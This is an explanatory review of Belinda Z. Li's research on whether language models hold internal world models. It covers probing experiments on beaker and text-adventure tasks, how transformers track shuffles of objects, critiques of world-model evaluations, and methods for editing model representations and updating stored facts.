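# Belinda Z. Li on language models as models of the world, the user and themselves

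## The claim that language models represent the world, and the first test of it

Belinda Z. Li is a computer scientist who studies what happens inside language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, and how engineers can use it. Li did a PhD at MIT from 2020 to 2026, with Jacob Andreas as advisor. Andreas and others collaborated on most of the research.

Li states the position that ties this research together in the abstract of a March 2026 talk at the University of Chicago, *World Models, User Models, and Self Models in AI Systems* (Li, 2026). Language models get facts wrong, adapt badly to the people who use them, and explain their answers in ways that do not match how they reached them. Li argues that neural networks are not bound to fail in these ways, because language models already learn structured internal models of the world, the user and themselves, and developers can use these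 to build more reliable systems.

Li's evidence differs a good deal between the world, the user and the self. For the world, Li looks inside trained models and reports finding representations of the situation a text describes. For the user, Li adds a statistical framework outside the language model to help it ask about and track a person's preferences. For the self, Li develops training methods that teach a model to explain its own computations. As the abstract describes them, only the work on the world studies something a model learns from ordinary training alone. The general thesis therefore depends heavily on that work, which began with a 2021 study.

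### What there is to look for

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text and can then generate it. It splits text into small pieces, roughly words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each piece, called the piece's internal representation. The network uses the final lists to compute a probability for every word that might come next. Training adjusts the network until it predicts the next word well. Nobody ever shows it the objects that the text describes, such as a room or a key, or a diagram of who owns what.

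In the recorded lecture *Language Models as World Models*, Andreas (2024) illustrates the puzzle with an old story about buying a present. Janet wants to get Jack a top, but Penny objects that he already has one. In 2020, GPT-3, then one of the best models, continued the story with a plausible dialogue between the right characters, but had Janet announce that she would get Jack a top. The model may have learned only how such conversations usually run, or it may have had some record of the situation and used it poorly. The text it wrote is compatible with both explanations.

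The world state is the set of facts that hold at a given moment in the situation a text describes, such as which box is empty. A world model here means internal representations that encode the world state, change when the text changes that state, and affect what the language model writes. Researchers look for the encoding with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a chosen fact from the language model's internal representations. To test whether the language model uses what the probe reads, they use an intervention, which means changing an internal representation and observing how the output changes.

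### The argument that text is not enough

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system that learns only from text cannot learn meaning, even in principle. They distinguish form, the marks or sounds of a language, from meaning, which they define as a relation between forms and something outside language. Formally, meaning is a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is what a speaker can use *e* to communicate. To understand an expression is to recover *i* from *e*. Text contains only *e*'s, so on this view more text does not help.

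Their best-known illustration is an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands and listens to two English speakers exchange messages. It is very good at statistics and eventually learns to impersonate one of the speakers in small talk. Then the other speaker sends instructions for building a catapult out of coconuts and asks for suggestions. The octopus has never connected words like "rope" or "coconut" with the objects they refer to, so it can only imitate earlier replies to similar messages. In a second example, a model that had seen every Java program on GitHub, but never the result of running one, would have no way to learn what running a program does.

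Bender and Koller granted that a language model's internal representations capture aspects of meaning, such as which words are similar, but called this a weak reflection of actual meaning. They also pointed to tests on which BERT, a language model from 2018, had seemed to reason but had in fact picked up regularities in how the questions were written. That warning became relevant to the study that set out to answer them.

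### Reading a situation out of a model

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, presented their experiments as an empirical response. Their opening example describes a room with a chest that contains only a key, followed by the sentence "You pick up the key." The chest is now empty, although the text doesn't mention this. The story can continue with the player using the key or doing something unrelated, but not with the player taking an apple out of the chest. A network would predict text better if it kept track of such changes.

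"Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models" defines what a model would have to keep track of using information states. The concept comes from dynamic semantics, a branch of linguistics that treats each sentence as an update to what a listener knows. A situation makes every proposition, such as *empty(chest)* or *contains(chest, key)*, either true or false. An information state is the set of all situations compatible with the text so far. Before any text, it includes every consistent situation. The sentence "The only thing in the chest is an old key" rules out situations where the chest holds something else. In those that remain, *contains(chest, key)* is always true and *contains(chest, apple)* is always false. Whether somebody has eaten the apple is still unknown, since it is true in some of them and false in others. An information state therefore amounts to a label of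 true, false or unknown for each proposition, and the hypothesis was that a language model's internal representations encode those labels.

The texts came from two small domains. Alchemy describes seven beakers of colored liquid ("the first beaker has 1 green") and then gives human-written instructions to pour, drain or mix them. No proposition about the beakers is ever unknown. TextWorld generates text adventure games in which a player walks between rooms, opens containers and picks things up. Facts about places the player hasn't explored can stay unknown.

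The models were BART, from 2019, and T5, from 2020. The versions used had 139 million and 220 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which is tiny by 2026 standards. Both had learned from large general collections of text. Li and colleagues trained them further on text from the two domains, still only to predict what comes next, and froze them before training any probe.

The probe has three parts. The first writes a proposition as an English sentence, such as "the third beaker has 2 red", runs it through the same language model and averages the resulting representations into one list of numbers, *p*. The second averages the model's representations of the relevant words in the original text into another list, *h*. In Alchemy these are the words that first describe the beaker, and in TextWorld they are all mentions of the object. The third part, a classifier, compares *p*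 and *h*. For a beaker, it computes *p* · (*Wh* + *b*) for every possible content and picks the highest score. For TextWorld, it computes a similar score for each of the labels true, false and unknown. Only the classifier's weights, *W* and *b*, are trained on labeled situations.

The classifier is deliberately simple. Andreas explained that if it were a deep network, its success might show only that the classifier itself had learned to follow the instructions. A linear classifier is too weak to work out the result of three pourings, so whatever it reads off should already be in the language model's numbers.

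BART and T5 process the input in both directions, so a later instruction can alter the representation of an earlier word. This is why a beaker's final contents can be found in the representations of the words that state its initial contents. In the left-to-right models that are now standard, later instructions cannot alter earlier representations, which is one reason the details of these findings may not apply to current systems.

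Li and colleagues measured how often the probe got an individual beaker or object entirely right and how often it got the complete state right.

| What was tested | Alchemy, complete state | Alchemy, per beaker | TextWorld, complete state | TextWorld, per object or pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 14.3% | 75.5% | 53.8% | 96.9% |
| Probe on BART | 7.6% | 75.0% | 48.7% | 95.2% |
| Probe on T5 without training on the domain | 4.3% | 74.1% | 38.9% | 94.3% |
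| Probe on a randomly initialized network | 0.4% | 64.9% | 11.3% | 74.5% |
| Guess: nothing has changed | 0.0% | 62.7% | 9.7% | 74.1% |
| Guess: the most common final state | 0.0% | 32.4% | 1.8% | 81.8% |

In Alchemy, T5 looks quite good when scored per beaker, but an untrained network with random weights scores only about ten points lower. On complete states, T5 is far ahead of every baseline but still wrong six times out of seven.

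Part of this is compounding, since a complete state requires seven correct beakers and 0.755 to the seventh power is about 0.14, almost exactly T5's score. The rest is because each instruction in Alchemy changes at most two of the seven beakers, so at any point most of them still hold what they held at the start. Someone who ignores the instructions will get most beakers right but almost never a complete state, because at least one beaker has always changed.

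Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, sorted the Alchemy cases into easy and hard ones. In 62.7% of cases, the beaker was in its initial state. In 32.4%, it was empty, which can often be inferred from the instruction "drain the fourth beaker" without knowing what the beaker held. These two groups overlap, and together they make up 87.6% of the data. The probe got 86.8% of these easy cases right. It got 3.1% right on the remaining 12.4% of the data, which require combining the initial contents with what happened later.

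This result also undermines the complete-state score. If the probe solves 3.1% of the hard cases, at most about 3 in 100 complete states can include a hard beaker that it got right, so most of the complete states it recovered must have contained only unchanged and empty beakers. The error analysis in the 2021 paper's appendix supports this. When the probe on BART was wrong about a beaker, it predicted "empty" 63.2% of the time and the initial contents the other 36.8%, so it hardly ever gave any other wrong answer.

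There is some evidence on the other side. Li and colleagues also trained a full BART decoder, which is much more powerful than a linear probe, to write out the final state from BART's representations. It got 53.5% of complete Alchemy states right, against 7.6% for the linear probe, and 0% when the representations came from a randomly initialized network. So the trained network's representations contain useful information that the random network's do not. But a decoder that strong may be computing some of the effects of pouring and mixing itself, which is why they used a simple probe in the first place. The Alchemy results show that BART and T5 represent that a beaker has been drained, but not that either model works out what is in a beaker after a mixture.

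The TextWorld results look better, with 53.8% of complete states correct compared with 11.3% for the random network, although Kim and Schuster judged that the study's other experiments had similar problems. The probe mislabeled 11.8% of propositions about the direction from one room to another, even though the layout of the rooms never varied, but only 0.04% of those about whether a container is open. This is probably because a single line of text can state that a chest is open, whereas the direction between two rooms often has to be worked out from moves that lie far apart.

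Li and colleagues also concluded that the models owe this ability mainly to their general training on text, and much less to the extra training on beakers and games. The TextWorld results support this conclusion. BART got 23.2% of complete states right with general training only, while the best network with domain training only got 14.4%. In Alchemy the corresponding figures were 1.1% and 1.5%, too close to favor either kind of training on complete states.

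### Splicing two situations together

None of this shows that the models use what the probe reads, because a probe can pick up a fact that leaves a trace in the numbers but doesn't affect what the model writes next. The last experiment in the 2021 study tests whether the models use such facts, on a version of Alchemy with computer-generated instructions.

The experiment starts with two texts that describe the same beakers. One ends with an instruction to drain the first beaker, the other with an instruction to drain the second. T5 encodes both. The experimenters then take the encoding of the first text and replace the representations of the words that describe the second beaker with the corresponding ones from the other text. No input text would have produced this combination. If the representation of each beaker's description carries that beaker's current state, the combined encoding should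 represent both beakers as empty, and the model should stop proposing to pour from or mix either of them.

With the spliced encoding, 75.4% of the instructions that T5 generated were possible in a situation where both beakers were empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% with the two intact encodings. The intact figures are well above zero because many instructions concern some other beaker and are possible either way. For BART, the figure rose from 20.4% and 16.1% to 57.7%. When T5 was given an intact text that drained one beaker, 93.0% of its instructions for the first text and 87.2% for the second were consistent with that beaker being empty. Given those rates, 75.4% for two empty beakers at once is not far below what one would expect.

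This is the strongest evidence in the paper. It shows that the model represents a beaker's contents in a particular place, at least roughly, and that moving that representation changes the output in the direction one would predict. It has the same limitation as before, because both beakers are drained completely and the model never has to combine an old state with a new event. In 2024, Andreas called it a very crude version of the test. Andreas also gave a deflationary account of these world models, in which the network probably keeps the most recent information from the text about each object, along with its implications. The TextWorld results give little support to the idea of a fixed place. There the probe recovered 50.4% of complete states from T5 when it looked at mentions of the wrong object, against 53.8% for the right one.

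### How much the 2021 study claimed

Li and colleagues wrote that training on text appears to produce models of meaning "in this narrow sense": the representations divide up by entity, a probe can query them, and an experimenter can edit them with predictable effects. Bender and Koller could accept all the paper's results and keep their conclusion, because for them meaning is a relation to something outside language, and nothing in Alchemy connects the word "beaker" to glass. The people who trained the probe supplied the link between the representations and the facts. The study does count against the cruder view that a model trained on text contains only statistics about which words occur together, because the spliced encoding represents the second beaker as empty, which is hard to describe in those terms.

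The authors acknowledged the limits of their results. Even in the best case, the probe failed to recover the complete state in many cases, though most people would find the tasks very simple. The worlds contained a handful of objects, and the authors gave the coconut catapult as an example of the far richer situations they had not tested.

Newer results have superseded these on whether language models can keep track of objects in a story. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) gave 48 people and a range of models short stories about objects being moved around. People's accuracy in recalling where an object had ended up fell from 87.2% for the simplest stories to 65.0% for the most complex ones they read. Two models with about 70 billion parameters stayed close to perfect throughout. A model with 410 million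 parameters, about twice the size of the T5 in the 2021 study, matched the human level when it only had to rate the correct ending as more probable than an incorrect one.

Correct answers do not show how a model produces them, though. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found that larger models collect the relevant facts when they reach the question, rather than updating a full world state sentence by sentence.

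The splice shows that changing T5's representation of a beaker changes what T5 writes. It does not show that T5's mistakes come from wrong representations, which is the limit that matters most for Li's later thesis. When T5 proposes to pour from an empty beaker, it might have correctly represented the beaker as empty but failed to use that representation. If so, improving a model's representation of the world would do little to stop it from writing false things. Li and colleagues named the source of such mistakes as a key question and left it open.

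## How models follow a changing situation, and what probes can prove

In the 2021 experiments with beakers, a model could answer most questions from the text's last statement about each beaker. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, chose a task where this doesn't work. The model reads a series of shuffles of a few objects and has to give their current order, which depends on every shuffle so far. The task is like following a ball under moving cups. Researchers use the term "state tracking" for working out the current state of the world from a starting point and a sequence of changes.

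### Why shuffling stands in for other problems

Li and colleagues write each shuffle as a string of digits. The string 42315 sends the first object to the fourth place and the fourth to the first, so ABCDE becomes DBCAE. If 12534 comes next, the order becomes DBAEC.

With five or more objects, the task is as hard as a large class of other tracking problems. David Barrington proved in 1986 that every problem in the class NC¹ can be rewritten as a series of such shuffles. NC¹ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth grows only logarithmically with the input's length. They include evaluating a logical expression and running a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one symbol at a time. With three objects the task is easier, and a circuit of fixed depth can solve it for a series of any length. Li and colleagues used both versions.

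But the mathematician does the rewriting, not the model, so a model that has learned to shuffle five objects can't necessarily track the location of a key in a story.

### Four ways to keep up with the shuffles

A transformer, the network design behind most current language models, passes information up through its layers and from earlier words to later ones. It can't send a result back down to a lower layer, so each step that depends on the previous result needs at least one more layer. Li and colleagues considered four algorithms a transformer might use.

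The sequential algorithm works out the order after the first shuffle, then after the second, and so on. Eight shuffles take about eight layers.

The associative algorithm merges neighboring shuffles before applying them to the objects. With eight shuffles, the first round merges 1 with 2, 3 with 4, 5 with 6, and 7 with 8. The second round merges these pairs into two groups of four, and the third produces a single shuffle equivalent to all eight. This takes three rounds instead of eight steps, and a hundred shuffles need only seven rounds. If *a*ₜ is the shuffle at position *t*, the representation at that position after *l* rounds holds the product of the 2ˡ shuffles ending with *a*ₜ. The shuffles can be grouped in any way, as long as they stay in their original order.

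The parallel algorithm finishes in a fixed number of layers, however long the series is. Such an algorithm exists for three objects, but it can't exist for five if a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true.

The parity-associative algorithm first uses parity to rule out half of the possible final orders. Any shuffle can be built out of swaps of two objects, and its parity is whether that takes an odd or an even number of swaps. To find the parity of a whole series, a model only has to count the odd shuffles, whatever their order. For example, ABC can only become ABC, BCA or CAB after an even number of swaps. The model then uses the associative method to choose among the rest.

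Each algorithm should leave its own pattern in the model's internal representations. Researchers can look for these patterns by training two linear probes at every layer, one to predict the current order and one to predict its parity.

The other way is activation patching, the same kind of splice as in the 2021 study. Li and colleagues took two series that differ only in the first shuffle. They ran the model on the altered series but, at one layer, overwrote the representations of the first few shuffles with those from the original series. If the output returns to the original answer, the overwritten stretch held what the model needed. They scored this as

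(*D*patched − *D*altered) / (*D*original − *D*altered),

where *D* is the log probability of the original answer minus that of the altered answer. A score of 0 means that patching changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the original answer.

In the example with eight shuffles, restoring position 1 is enough before the first round. After that, the first shuffle affects the final answer through position 2, then 4, then 8.

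| Algorithm | Share of orders a probe can read | Parity | Stretch that patching must restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Grows by equal steps per layer | Grows with the order, or stays unreadable | Grows by one position per layer |
| Parallel | Jumps to 100% at a fixed layer | Jumps to 100% at a fixed layer | Jumps from the first position to the whole series |
| Associative | Doubles with each layer | Grows with the order, or stays unreadable | Doubles with each layer |
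| Parity-associative | Doubles with each layer | Reaches 100% at an early, fixed layer | Doubles if the two answers share a parity, otherwise jumps early |

### What the models learned

Li and colleagues generated a million series of 100 shuffles and kept a tenth of them for analysis. Most experiments used a 160-million-parameter Pythia model already trained on general text. Others used larger and smaller Pythia and GPT-2 models, some with no earlier training. The researchers trained each model to output the correct order after each shuffle.

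The trained models matched either the associative or the parity-associative pattern, and probing and patching always gave the same answer about which one. Li and colleagues found no sign of the sequential or the parallel algorithm. The absence of the sequential algorithm is not very surprising, since the main model has 12 layers and could not have followed 100 shuffles one layer at a time. The absence of the parallel algorithm is more informative, because it would have fit in the model when there were three objects.

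Other observations support the parity interpretation. In the early layers of the parity-associative models, some attention heads (the components that fetch information from earlier positions) attend almost exclusively to odd shuffles, while no heads in the associative models do. With three objects, the representations of the six possible orders form a triangular prism, with the even orders on one face and the odd orders on the opposite one. Patching the middle layers of the parity-associative models produces answers with the wrong parity, as expected if they use that algorithm.

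Models that differed only in the order of their training data sometimes learned different algorithms. Size had little effect on which one they learned. Pythia models pretrained on text mostly learned the associative algorithm, while those without pretraining mostly learned the parity-associative one. GPT-2 models split about evenly whether or not they were pretrained.

The choice of algorithm matters because the associative models generally handled longer series better. Both kinds were almost perfect up to about the length they had trained on, then got much worse soon after it. In the parity-associative models, the parity shortcut stayed correct on longer series than the order did. The associative algorithm itself doesn't explain the sudden drop, since an eighth round would take it to 256 shuffles. The models had probably learned a version specific to the lengths they had trained on.

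Li and colleagues could also influence which algorithm a model learned. When they first trained a model to predict only the parity, it then learned the parity-associative algorithm, even if it was a Pythia model that would otherwise have learned the associative one. When they first trained new models to predict the next item in artificial documents where some shuffles tend to occur together, the models always learned the associative algorithm. Training first on documents made of random shuffles had no effect.

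### Whether this is simulation

The 2021 study described its models as performing "implicit simulation", which suggests that they update their picture of the situation event by event. The 2025 study found no such updating, but Li still uses the word. In MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* (2025), Li says that transformers "perform simulation by associative scan". Li also suggests that developers might do better to build on this approach than to make models reason step by step as people do.

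The word is used loosely here. In the example with eight shuffles, the second round merges shuffles 5 to 8 into one. The merged shuffle describes what those four would do to any starting order, not the order of the objects at any moment, and the model computes it before it has computed the order they apply to. The middle layers hold something closer to partial instructions for rearranging the objects than to a record of where they are.

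These findings fit the term "world model" better than "simulation". By the last layers, the representation at each position encodes the current order, changes with each shuffle and determines the output, which is all that the definition used here requires. The definition doesn't cover how the model computes that order. Most of the layers contain no earlier state of the objects, so a researcher couldn't use them to watch the situation unfold or to correct it halfway through.

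The models in the 2021 study learned only to continue text, while those in the 2025 study received the correct order after every shuffle during training. The later study therefore shows what a transformer can learn when it is trained on the state directly, and is weaker evidence that it would learn the same thing from ordinary text.

### What a probe or a patch can establish

A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. A linear probe can also fail even when the information is present. In some associative models, no linear probe could read the parity at any layer, although these models gave the correct order, which determines the parity.

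Patching can show that the model uses the information and where it moves within the network, but not what the network computes from it. Li and colleagues say the patterns they found are "necessary, but not sufficient" for an algorithm, and they expect the real mechanism to be more complicated. They also leave open whether models use the same mechanisms for situations described in ordinary language.

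Tang and colleagues have since tested this on short English stories about objects in seven boxes, using models not trained for the task. At the last word before the answer, they trained one set of probes to predict which box each object was in and another to predict whether it was in the box the question asked about. In CodeLlama-13B, a model from 2023, the first set's accuracy stayed below 30% for objects the story had mentioned (chance is about 12%), while the second set's got close to 90% (chance is 50%). The researchers found no sign that the model worked through the changes layer by layer. They suspect this is because English names the objects and boxes, so a model can look them up instead of computing a chain of changes.

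In their account, the model seems to tag a removed object as gone without regard to which box it was in. If so, when the hat is in Box 3 and the text says to remove the hat from Box 0, the model should wrongly treat the hat as gone from Box 3. CodeLlama-13B made this mistake in 84% of such stories and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B in 49%. Erasing the tag brought the hat back in 66% and 59% of those failures, respectively. Because the account predicted a new error and a way to repair many cases of it, these results support it more strongly than a matching curve would.

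### Good predictions from a bad map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. By the usual standards, the models had learned the map, since they almost always proposed a turn that exists and a linear probe identified the taxi's current intersection with 91% to 99% accuracy.

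Those standards are easier to meet than they look. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect Four in which two players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 disks, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

They therefore ran two stricter tests. The compression test checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. The distinction test checks whether it allows different continuations, in line with the real map, after routes that reach different states. A model trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 out of 1 for compression and found only 20% of the continuations that tell two states apart. A model trained on random walks found all of them but scored only 0.50 for compression,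 although the probe read its location correctly 99% of the time. The street map the researchers reconstructed from its routes contained streets running in impossible directions.

The flaws in the map had practical consequences. When the researchers replaced 1% of the turns with random legal ones, the shortest-route model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, and at 10% it fell to 8%. The model trained on random walks still produced 97% valid routes with half its turns replaced, so a model with a flawed map can still navigate reliably. The scores also depend on the probability threshold above which a continuation counts as one the model allows. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes a method without such a threshold, but agrees that probes can make a world model look sounder than it is.

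In a second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested how a trained model handles a new task. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet and searched for a formula that fit its predictions. They got a different formula for each of five samples, and none resembled Newton's law. In one formula, the force depended only on the cosine of a cosine of a mass. A simple learner that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the right law every time.

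Kepler also predicted orbits very well without knowing Newton's law, as the study points out. So the transformer may have had a usable description of orbits, just not the one the researchers were looking for. But the result does show that we can't infer from excellent predictions that a system has the particular world model a physicist would have in mind.

Vafa and colleagues took models trained on the board game Othello and trained them further to output the board. The boards often had wrong squares but still allowed exactly the right next moves. The models had recovered "enough of" the board for the task they had learned. Vafa and colleagues connect this with earlier work that analyzed the inside of such a model and described a "bag of heuristics", many small rules that each apply to a few squares. One rule marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's when a player has just moved to A4 and both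 B4 and C4 are occupied. This is often right, and other rules correct it when it isn't. There is also evidence that the model uses its representation of the board to choose moves. The two findings are compatible, since a model can rely on a board it has pieced together from rules of thumb.

Li's results partly support the skeptics. The parity-associative models combine a shortcut with a structured method, and Li and colleagues suspect that part of the computation after the shortcut relies on memorized patterns. Li said in an MIT article that models which use a heuristic early in training build it into their mechanisms and then tend to generalize worse. In the same article, Vafa, who was not involved in the research, called it significant progress.

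The remaining disagreement is partly about training. A model that gives the right order after every shuffle must treat any two series of shuffles that lead to the same order alike, so it passes something close to the compression test within its training length. The taxi models were trained only on turns. This is closer to how language models learn, since most text never states the full situation it describes, so the taxi results are the more relevant warning for Li's general thesis.

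### Where current models stand

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (November 2026) introduces StateBench, which sorts tracking problems into four levels. At the easiest level, a variable keeps its first value. At the second, new values can replace old ones. The third adds updates that depend on the variable's current value, such as adding 5 to it, and the hardest lets variables swap values, as in the shuffling task.

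Four recent models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, did well on the two easier levels. On the two harder ones, they fell to chance once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens, or pieces of text. Two open models with 7 billion parameters were at chance on swaps at every length. The open models did much better when the variables were presented as "magic numbers" hidden in a text than when the same problem was about spreadsheet cells. A model that had extracted the underlying situation should do about equally well on both versions.

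The benchmark study also included small transformers trained from scratch, which never fully learned the swaps, even at the lengths they were trained on. Li's models did learn them. One likely reason is that they received the correct state after every change, while the benchmark's transformers received it only at the end, though the problems also differed in other ways.

Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, gave the five-object task to models without special training. When it had to answer directly, a model with 27 billion parameters got 3 of 100 cases with two shuffles right, and it usually just repeated the latest shuffle. A model with 0.8 billion parameters got 296 of 299 single shuffles right but only 2 of 299 pairs. Yet a small classifier on that model's internal representations correctly read every shuffle in 299 series of more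 than 43,000 shuffles each, and an ordinary program could then combine them. The model had registered each shuffle but could not combine them itself, so anyone relying on a probe for individual events would have greatly overestimated how well it tracked the situation.

When the larger model could write out intermediate steps, it got 96 of the 100 pairs right and every series of 8, 16 and 32 shuffles. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol also wrote out their steps, and each solved all five of Lee's documents in which five people swap rooms 1,000 times. Sonnet wrote about 28 tokens of reasoning per swap. Much of the state tracking in such answers probably happens in the written text, so probing the internal representations is not the obvious way to find it.

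## Keeping a model's beliefs consistent and up to date

A language model can represent a situation well enough to answer questions about it and still contradict itself, or repeat a fact that a later sentence has made untrue. Li and various co-authors have tried to fix this by having models describe the situation in words and by editing the facts that models draw on. Most recently, they have proposed training models on how consistent their answers are with one another.

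### How coherent current models are

Researchers who measure this usually take a model's "beliefs" to be the probabilities it gives when asked. *BASIL* (2025) uses this definition without assuming that the probabilities match anything inside the network.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tests whether such probabilities follow some basic rules. The probabilities of all possible outcomes should add up to one, an event shouldn't be more probable than a broader event that includes it, and two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability. Models often broke these rules when the questions came in separate conversations, but the stronger models mostly followed them within a single dialogue. That may be because a model can match its answers to earlier ones in the same dialogue, in which case their consistency is weak evidence of a stable belief.

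The same study tested whether models follow Bayes' rule, the correct way to revise probabilities given new evidence. Without written reasoning, they did not, even in a simple setting where a formula gives the exact answer. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) concluded in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* that models do not follow the rule consistently.

Other results are more favorable. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger models follow the theorem more closely than smaller ones. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), two models, one of them the now dated GPT-4o, combined evidence almost optimally in a scenario about doctors and nurses, but their stated probabilities changed substantially with the order of the questions.

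### Writing the situation down

The 2021 study with beakers left open whether a model writes false things because it represents the situation wrongly or because it fails to use a correct representation. In *Language Modeling with Latent Situations*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2022) approached this question practically, by pushing models to represent situations better and checking whether the text improved.

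They added short descriptions of the situation, such as "the chest is open", to some of the training texts. For BART, they attached a second decoder that had to produce the description from BART's internal representations, which was possible only if those representations contained the facts. Once trained, BART continued texts without writing any descriptions. For GPT-3, the larger model in the study, they put worked examples in the prompt, without retraining the model, so that it wrote a description before each continuation.

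Descriptions are expensive to write by hand, so most texts had none, and the method had to fill them in. For a text *T* followed by *T′*, it looks for the description *S* with the highest value of

*p*(*S* | *T*) · *p*(*T′* | *S*).

The first factor is high if the description is predictable from what came before, and the second is high if the description helps predict what comes next. Suppose a player walks up to a chest, and in the next line takes a key out of it. "The chest is locked" may fit the first line, but it makes the next line very unlikely. "The chest is open and contains a key" scores well on both factors. The model proposes several descriptions, the method keeps the best one, and training continues on the enlarged set. This is easier than describing a situation during normal use, when nobody knows the next line yet.

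With 1,000 training texts, 500 of them with descriptions, the share of coherent next actions in TextWorld rose from 79.4% to 83.4%. Adding 9,000 texts without descriptions did about as well, at 83.6%. TRIP is a collection of five-sentence stories that a model has to judge as physically plausible or not. Accuracy on it rose from 36.5% to 43.6%, but the filled-in descriptions added nothing to the 500 supplied ones. The TextWorld gain is somewhat uncertain because it is less than 1.5 times its standard error if the runs are treated as independent.

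The content of the descriptions also mattered. Complete descriptions of the TextWorld house, including rooms the player had never seen, gave 78.0%, slightly worse than no descriptions. Descriptions limited to facts already known and relevant to the next action gave 81.5%.

Training aimed at the representations made the text better, so some incoherent text probably comes from poor representations. The technique is now outdated, because current models that reason in writing before they answer do roughly what GPT-3 needed special examples to do, as in Lee's room-swapping test.

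### Editing a representation

Stating a fact in the prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. In an example from Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023), in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, the prompt mentions Anita's law office and the model goes on to call Anita a nurse. Their method, REMEDI, writes the fact into the model's representation of the name. It averages the representations of the words that state the fact into one list of numbers, *h*fact, and replaces the representation of the name, *h*name, with

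*h*name + *Wh*fact + *b*.

REMEDI learns *W* and *b* that make the model write text consistent with the fact, so its training, unlike a probe's, depends directly on what the model does with the edited representation.

The main tests used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Given one sentence from a person's biography, GPT-J ranked the right occupation first out of 28 in 55% of cases. The edit raised this to 71%, even though it used only the sentence already in the prompt. The information had reached the model but wasn't attached to the name strongly enough to affect the answer. This is more direct evidence that some errors start in the representation than the 2022 results were.

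REMEDI can also override what a model learned in training. When a prompt stated a new fact that contradicted an old one, GPT-J rated the new fact as more likely 80.2% of the time, compared with 98.2% after a REMEDI edit. ROME, which changes the network's weights, reached 100% but also altered about 21% of the predictions about similar people and things, which REMEDI left unchanged. REMEDI can still change facts beyond the one being edited. After an edit that said the mathematician Leonhard Euler worked in opera, GPT-J described him as a composer born in Venice.

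An edit like this can correct an answer, but it lasts only while the model processes one text. Someone has to supply both the fact and the name it applies to, and the method doesn't detect when facts have changed.

### Editing a store of facts

*Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) deals with changing news. Many systems give a language model recent information through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software stores documents, finds the ones most similar to a question and puts them in the prompt. The software adds new documents without changing the old ones. After Queen Elizabeth II's death, the store may therefore hold both an article about King Charles III and an older one that names Elizabeth as Scotland's head of state, and the system may well retrieve the older one.

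Their system, ERASE, revises old entries each time a document arrives. An entry is a short sentence with a dated record of when it was true or false. ERASE first retrieves the entries most similar to the new document, and a language model labels each one as supported, unaffected or contradicted. The model then tries to rewrite each contradicted entry as something true, using the document and the entries that are still true. If it can't, the entry stays in the store, marked false from the document's date. Finally, the model extracts new facts from the document and adds them to the store.

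Li and colleagues give the example of an entry that reads "Mary and Bob work at UPS". If UPS fires Mary, the entry becomes "Bob works at UPS". The entry "Mary is coworkers with Bob" is harder to update when Mary moves to Amazon. If another entry lists Quinn as working at Amazon, ERASE can change Mary's coworker to Quinn, although the document never mentions Quinn.

The researchers built two tests. One pairs 1,149 news articles about facts that changed between November 2021 and April 2024 with 1,409 multiple-choice questions. The options include every answer that was correct at some point, so an outdated answer is always available. The other test has 100 conversations between language models playing people whose jobs and hobbies change. In half of them the speakers mention every change, and in the other half some changes have to be inferred.

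After all the news articles had been added, ERASE beat ordinary retrieval by 13 percentage points with the model Mixtral-8x7B and by about 6 with Llama-3-8B. It also raised the accuracy of SelfRAG, a more elaborate retrieval method, from 36.8% to 47.9%. Results on the conversations were more mixed. The table shows accuracy on facts that had changed at least twice.

| What the system uses | Mixtral, changes stated | Mixtral, changes inferred | Llama, changes stated | Llama, changes inferred |
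|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored passages | 50.9% | 20.0% | 55.2% | 26.8% |
| Stored facts, never edited | 52.7% | 30.2% | 62.0% | 32.1% |
| Stored facts, edited (ERASE) | 57.9% | 27.2% | 65.2% | 31.7% |
| The whole conversation | 75.7% | 54.3% | not tested | not tested |

Part of the improvement comes from storing short facts instead of passages. Editing accounts for about 3 points of Llama's 10-point gain on stated changes. It didn't help at all on changes that must be inferred, such as Jane no longer being Bob's coworker after Bob leaves the company. These inferred changes matter most for a consistent picture of the world. Li and colleagues attribute the failures partly to retrieval, which finds entries that resemble the new document but misses others that depend on it, and partly to weak reasoning in models of this size. A stronger model could fix the reasoning but would still need to find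 the right entries.

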